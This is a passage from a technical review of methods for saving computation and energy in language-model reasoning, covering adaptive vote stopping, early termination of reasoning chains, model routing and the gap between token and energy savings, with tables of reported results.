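*Let's Sample Step by Step* (Aggarwal, Madaan et al., 2023) introduced a stopping rule called Adaptive-Consistency. The model generates one answer at a time. After each one, the program counts the votes for the leading answer and the runner-up, and calculates the probability that the model is more likely to give the leading answer than the runner-up. If that probability is above 95%, the program returns the leading answer. Otherwise it draws another sample, up to a limit of 40.

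The calculation starts by treating every possible split between the two answers as equally likely. The probability that the leader is truly ahead then equals the chance of getting more than *v*₂ heads in *v*₁ + *v*₂ + 1 tosses of a fair coin. With nine votes against one, that is the chance of at least two heads in 11 tosses, or 99.4%. The formula gives these stopping points:

| Votes for the runner-up | Votes the leader needs | Samples used |
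|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 6 | 7 |
| 2 | 8 | 10 |
| 3 | 9 | 12 |

A system can stop voting on the wrong answer when the first few samples happen to agree on it. If the model gives the right answer 60% of the time and the same wrong answer 40% of the time, the first four samples will all be wrong in 2.6% of cases.

Aggarwal and colleagues tested the rule on 17 benchmarks with three models of the time. The table compares the rule with a fixed-size vote. The fourth column gives the figures reported in the paper, and the fifth is the second column divided by the third.

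| Task | Samples, fixed vote | Samples, Adaptive-Consistency | Reported reduction | Ratio of the two averages | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 40 | 13.8 | 3.3× | 2.9× | −0.1 |
| Common sense | 40 | 15.8 | 2.9× | 2.5× | −0.2 |
| Symbolic reasoning | 40 | 13.1 | 3.8× | 3.1× | 0.0 |
| Code | 312.5 | 173.6 | 2.4× | 1.8× | +0.4 |

The reported reductions are probably averages of each benchmark's ratio, so easy benchmarks with very large savings influence them heavily. The ratio of the averages is a better guide to the computation saved. The paper's headline figure of 7.9 times fewer samples comes from a single benchmark, Boolean Expressions, where each question has only two possible answers. The average reduction across all benchmarks and models was 3.3 times, and accuracy fell by less than 0.1 points.

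A fixed vote of 40 samples is also a larger baseline than many newer models need, since their accuracy levels off at about nine. A developer could get much of the saving by choosing a smaller vote. It is fairer to compare the two methods at the same average number of samples. With an average of 10 on GSM8K, Adaptive-Consistency was about three percentage points more accurate than a fixed vote, because it used fewer samples on easy questions and more on those where the sampled answers disagreed.

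### Using the model's answer probabilities

When two answers are nearly tied, a vote needs a very large number of samples to separate them. *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, ASC-D, that tries to get more information from each sample. Just before a model writes the letter of a multiple-choice answer, it assigns each letter a probability. In one example, Llama-3.2-3B gave options A to D probabilities of 0.26, 0.43, 0.21 and 0.10. ASC-D uses all four numbers, while an ordinary vote records only the letter drawn.

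ASC-D's stopping test works like a series of bets. The program starts with a wealth of 1 and bets a fraction λ of it that the leading answer beats a given challenger. After each sample, it multiplies its wealth by

1 + λ × (probability of the leader − probability of the challenger)

If the leader is not truly ahead, the wealth does not tend to grow, so it is unlikely ever to become large. With four options and a permitted error rate of 5%, the program stops when its wealth against each of the three challengers exceeds 60. The 5% limit holds even though the program checks after every sample. Adaptive-Consistency's test doesn't guarantee its error limit under such repeated checks. In the best case, halving the gap between the top two answers doubles the number of samples needed instead of quadrupling it.

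Huang and colleagues tested ASC-D on 90 questions from a revised version of MMLU, with Qwen3-1.7B's answer probabilities artificially flattened. ASC-D used 46% to 96% fewer samples than a leading method that sees only the answers. With the natural probabilities and a limit of 128 samples, ASC-D identified the model's most likely answer in 90.8% of runs, compared with 89.3% for a method that saw only the answers. The gap was larger for Llama-3.2-1B, at 56.6% against 37.5%.

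The small gain for Qwen3-1.7B fits Bahuguna's observation that a model gives its answer letter a probability near one once its reasoning has led there. The other letters then have probabilities close to zero, which add almost no information beyond the letter itself. ASC-D also needs a known list of possible answers, and it finds the answer the model is most likely to give, which may be wrong.

### Watching many chains at once

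Adaptive-Consistency waits for each chain to finish before deciding whether to start another. Parallel-Probe, proposed by Zheng and colleagues, starts all the chains together and checks them as they run. Every 500 tokens, it makes each chain give its current answer and takes a vote. If the winning answer stays the same for a set number of checks, Parallel-Probe stops every chain. It also drops any chain that has disagreed with the majority for several checks in a row. Neither rule applies during a warm-up period, because early votes are unreliable. Without the warm-up, average accuracy for the smallest model fell from 25.8% to 23.5%.

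The method takes advantage of the long wait for the slowest chains. On average, the final majority answer first took the lead when the chains had reached 31% of the longest chain's length.

The table gives averages for Qwen3-8B on three mathematics contests. The last column shows the number of tokens that the system must generate one after another, which determines the waiting time.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Total tokens | Tokens in sequence |
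|---|---|---|---|
| Vote over 64 chains | 68.6 | 1,100,700 | 31,900 |
| Adaptive-Consistency, one chain at a time | 68.6 | 399,100 | 399,100 |
| Groups of eight chains until the answer is stable | 68.6 | 771,500 | 133,900 |
| 64 chains, each stopping when its own answer settles | 63.2 | 889,500 | 27,400 |
| Parallel-Probe | 68.5 | 824,900 | 21,600 |

Adaptive-Consistency used the fewest tokens by a wide margin, but at 50 tokens per second it would take more than two hours per problem, compared with about seven minutes for Parallel-Probe. Stopping each chain separately lowered accuracy by more than five points, probably because some chains settled on a wrong answer that they would later have corrected.

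Across four model sizes, Parallel-Probe used 22% to 26% fewer tokens than the full vote. Accuracy stayed within about half a point for three of the models, but fell from 47.0% to 45.1% for Qwen3-1.7B. These figures come from replaying stored chains, so they include no measurements of time or energy.

*Slim-SC* (2025) takes the opposite approach to pruning and drops chains that are too similar to one another. It usually matched the accuracy of a full vote with fewer tokens, but lost one to two points on GPQA with QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba.

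### Stopping a single chain

Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, estimated how much compute a perfect stopping rule could save. They ran six open reasoning models on AIME, MATH-500, GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench, with 16 reasoning chains per question. They divided each chain into steps of about 256 tokens, cut it off after every step and generated 16 answers from each cut-off point. They defined the peak as the earliest cut-off point with the highest share of right answers.

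| Benchmark | Thinking tokens generated after the peak (%) | Accuracy lost between the peak and the end (points) |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 to 2026 | 57.2 | 4.9 |
| MATH-500 | 78.8 | 1.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 61.4 | 17.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 59.9 | 12.4 |
| Average | 64.3 | 9.0 |

The measured loss of accuracy is probably an overestimate, because the peak is the best of many noisy measurements. Suppose a chain would give the right answer half the time wherever it stopped. The average chain had about 8,300 thinking tokens, or 32 steps. With 16 answers per step, the best step would score about 75% by luck, and the chain would seem to lose 25 points by the end. This would affect GPQA most, because models often waver between options there. In the tests by Zhou, Rong and Lin described earlier, using the answer key to stop each chain at its best point raised accuracy by only about two points.

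The 64.3% figure has a similar weakness. A chain that never leads to a right answer has zero accuracy throughout, so its peak is at the very start and all its tokens count as coming after the peak. Stopping such a chain immediately would save energy, but the system would have to predict that it could not answer the question correctly.

Guan and colleagues then compared three kinds of stopping decision, each made with perfect knowledge of the measurements. Full reasoning scored 72.3%.

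| Decision | Tokens needed to match full reasoning (%) | Highest accuracy reached (%) |
|---|---|---|
| For each question, reason fully or not at all | 71.4 | 73 |
| For each question, set a token limit in advance | 35.0 | 76 |
| For each chain, choose where to stop | 14.2 | 81 |

More flexible decisions do better, but noise also inflates their results more because there are more lucky measurements to choose from. Guan and colleagues tested three published methods, one of each kind, and all fell short of these ceilings.

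A practical stopping rule needs a signal that the answer has settled. *EAT* (Wang, McInerney and colleagues, 2025) inserts the marker that ends the reasoning and measures the entropy of the next token, which shows how unsure the model is about how to begin its answer. This entropy falls and then steadies as the answer settles, and the software ends the reasoning once the entropy stops fluctuating. The method cut tokens by 12% to 22% on MATH-500 and AIME 2025 without reducing accuracy. EAT measures entropy at a single position, whereas Bahuguna's entropy gate averaged it over the whole text and mostly measured how predictable the prose was. A small model can also do the checking for a larger one, as in a test where a 1.5-billion-parameter model decided when to stop a 70-billion-parameter Llama.

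Learned stopping rules take compute to develop. *TERMINATOR* (2026) trains a predictor of the best exit point, and preparing its training data took about 1,416 GPU-hours. If the predictor shortens chains of 16,000 tokens by 30%, it must run on about 200,000 prompts to save that much compute.

### Reopening a settled vote

A system can also check whether more computation is worthwhile after a vote. In the follow-up tests described earlier, Ma and Zhang added either eight new programs or eight more reasoned answers, then counted how many wrong answers this corrected and how many right answers it replaced with wrong ones. The table shows the changes per 100 cases for each level of agreement needed to replace the vote's answer.

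| Agreement needed | Rescued by programs | Spoiled by programs | Net change from eight more reasoned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 8 | 2.81 | 0.67 | +0.74 |
| 6 of 8 | 2.59 | 0 | +0.15 |
| 7 of 8 | 2.52 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 of 8 | 1.70 | 0 | 0 |

Requiring six programs to agree instead of five prevented every case in which a correct answer became wrong, while losing few corrections of wrong answers. When the original vote was wrong, the eight reasoned answers failed to agree in 60% of cases and repeated the wrong answer in 31%.

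A more accurate model rescued up to 9 cases per 100, but no combination was clearly more accurate than the better model alone. The largest lead over the better model's own 16-sample vote was 1.8 points, which could be due to chance. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B scored 69.6% alone and about 83.6% with eight answers from Qwen3-30B to correct it. A vote over those eight answers alone scored 84.0%, so the smaller model's 16 answers used energy without improving the result. These results come from 150 mathematics problems, and the strictest rules changed the answer on only a few of them.

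### Sending each question to the cheapest adequate model

A system can also save energy before generation starts by choosing which model answers each question. In the estimate by Jin and colleagues described earlier, a selector with perfect knowledge of each question's difficulty would cut energy use from 2.03 to 1.75 kilowatt-hours on LiveCodeBench and from 2.20 to 1.75 on MATH-500. It would be a coincidence for both benchmarks to have the same reduced total, so one of the two savings may be wrong.

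They also give a formula for a selector that makes mistakes:

energy = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ*Ne*ᵢ + *qNe*_max

Here *N* is the number of questions and *p*ᵢ is the share that the selector correctly places at difficulty level *i*. The lowest-energy adequate model for that level uses *e*ᵢ per question. The selector misjudges a share *q*, and those questions go to the largest model, which uses *e*_max per question. If the selector is right 80% of the time at every level, the energy saving falls from 14% to 11% on LiveCodeBench and from 20% to 16% on MATH-500.

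The formula is optimistic because it assumes that every misjudged question goes to the largest model, whereas a real selector would sometimes choose a model that is too small. *Intelligence per Watt* (2025) makes the same assumption. It estimates that perfect routing would use 80.4% less energy than sending every question to the largest model, and that a router with 80% accuracy would use 64.3% less, which is 80% of the ideal saving.

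*Measured Joules, Learned Routes* (2026) trains a small model to route questions using measured GPU energy instead of model size or price. The router receives a fixed penalty for a wrong answer and a reward for a right one, which shrinks as the chosen model's energy use rises relative to the alternatives. Model size alone can be a poor guide to energy use, because a small model may need far more tokens on a hard question. In a simulation, *Energy-Aware Routing to Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that the small model uses less energy on easy tasks and more on hard ones.

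The simplest rule is a fixed token limit on every chain, which requires no prediction. Jin and colleagues suggest a limit of 13,108 tokens, with an estimated energy saving of 14%, but that limit is suited to their models and benchmarks. On harder problems it could cut off chains that were about to succeed. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for instance, overtook three other models on AIME 2026 only when its limit rose well beyond 32,000 tokens.

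### Savings in tokens and savings in joules

Whether fewer samples use less energy depends on how busy the GPU is. In the measurements by Vellaisamy and colleagues described earlier, sixteen simultaneous requests to Llama-3.2-1B used only about 43% more energy than one. Adaptive-Consistency needs at least four samples. Generating four one after another on that GPU, with nothing else running, would use about 2.8 times as much energy as generating all sixteen at once. On a busy server, four samples would use about a quarter of the energy of sixteen.

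A system can avoid part of this loss by generating the first four samples together. This wastes no tokens because the rule never stops before the fourth sample. Larger groups would use the GPU better but generate more unneeded answers.

For a single long chain, counting tokens can instead understate the energy saved by stopping early. Under the SIMPLE law, shortening a Qwen3-1.7B chain from 11,896 to 4,063 tokens removes 66% of the tokens but 87% of the energy. On a lightly loaded GPU, the two percentages would be closer. Guan and colleagues' token counts also leave out the computation needed to decide when to stop.

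Few studies of stopping rules have measured energy. *QEIL v2* (2026) reports a 40% to 60% energy saving from stopping after 10 to 15 of 25 samples, but this is exactly the share of samples skipped, so the saving appears to be calculated from sample counts rather than measured.

*AgentStop* (Pham, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2026) uses energy as its main measure and studies AI agents that run on a user's own computer, where failed attempts can drain the battery. A small classifier predicts whether an attempt will succeed from the agent's least confident tokens, the length of each step and how much the step repeats the previous one. Each prediction uses less than 0.01 milliwatt-hours. With Qwen3-30B-A3B on hard research and coding tasks, stopping the unpromising attempts cut wasted energy by 15% to 20% and lost fewer than 5% of the successes. That saving applies only to energy spent on failed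 attempts, so if those used half of the total, the overall saving would be roughly 10%.

The clearest measurements come from outside language models. *Intelligence per Iteration* (2026) tests small networks that repeat the same computation until they solve a puzzle such as Sudoku. Letting the network decide when to halt cut the energy per correct answer by a factor of up to 2.3 compared with the best fixed number of repetitions. The saving came from puzzles the network solved early, while those it never solved ran to the limit. On one small device, a fixed number of repetitions reached the same accuracy just as early, and halting saved nothing.
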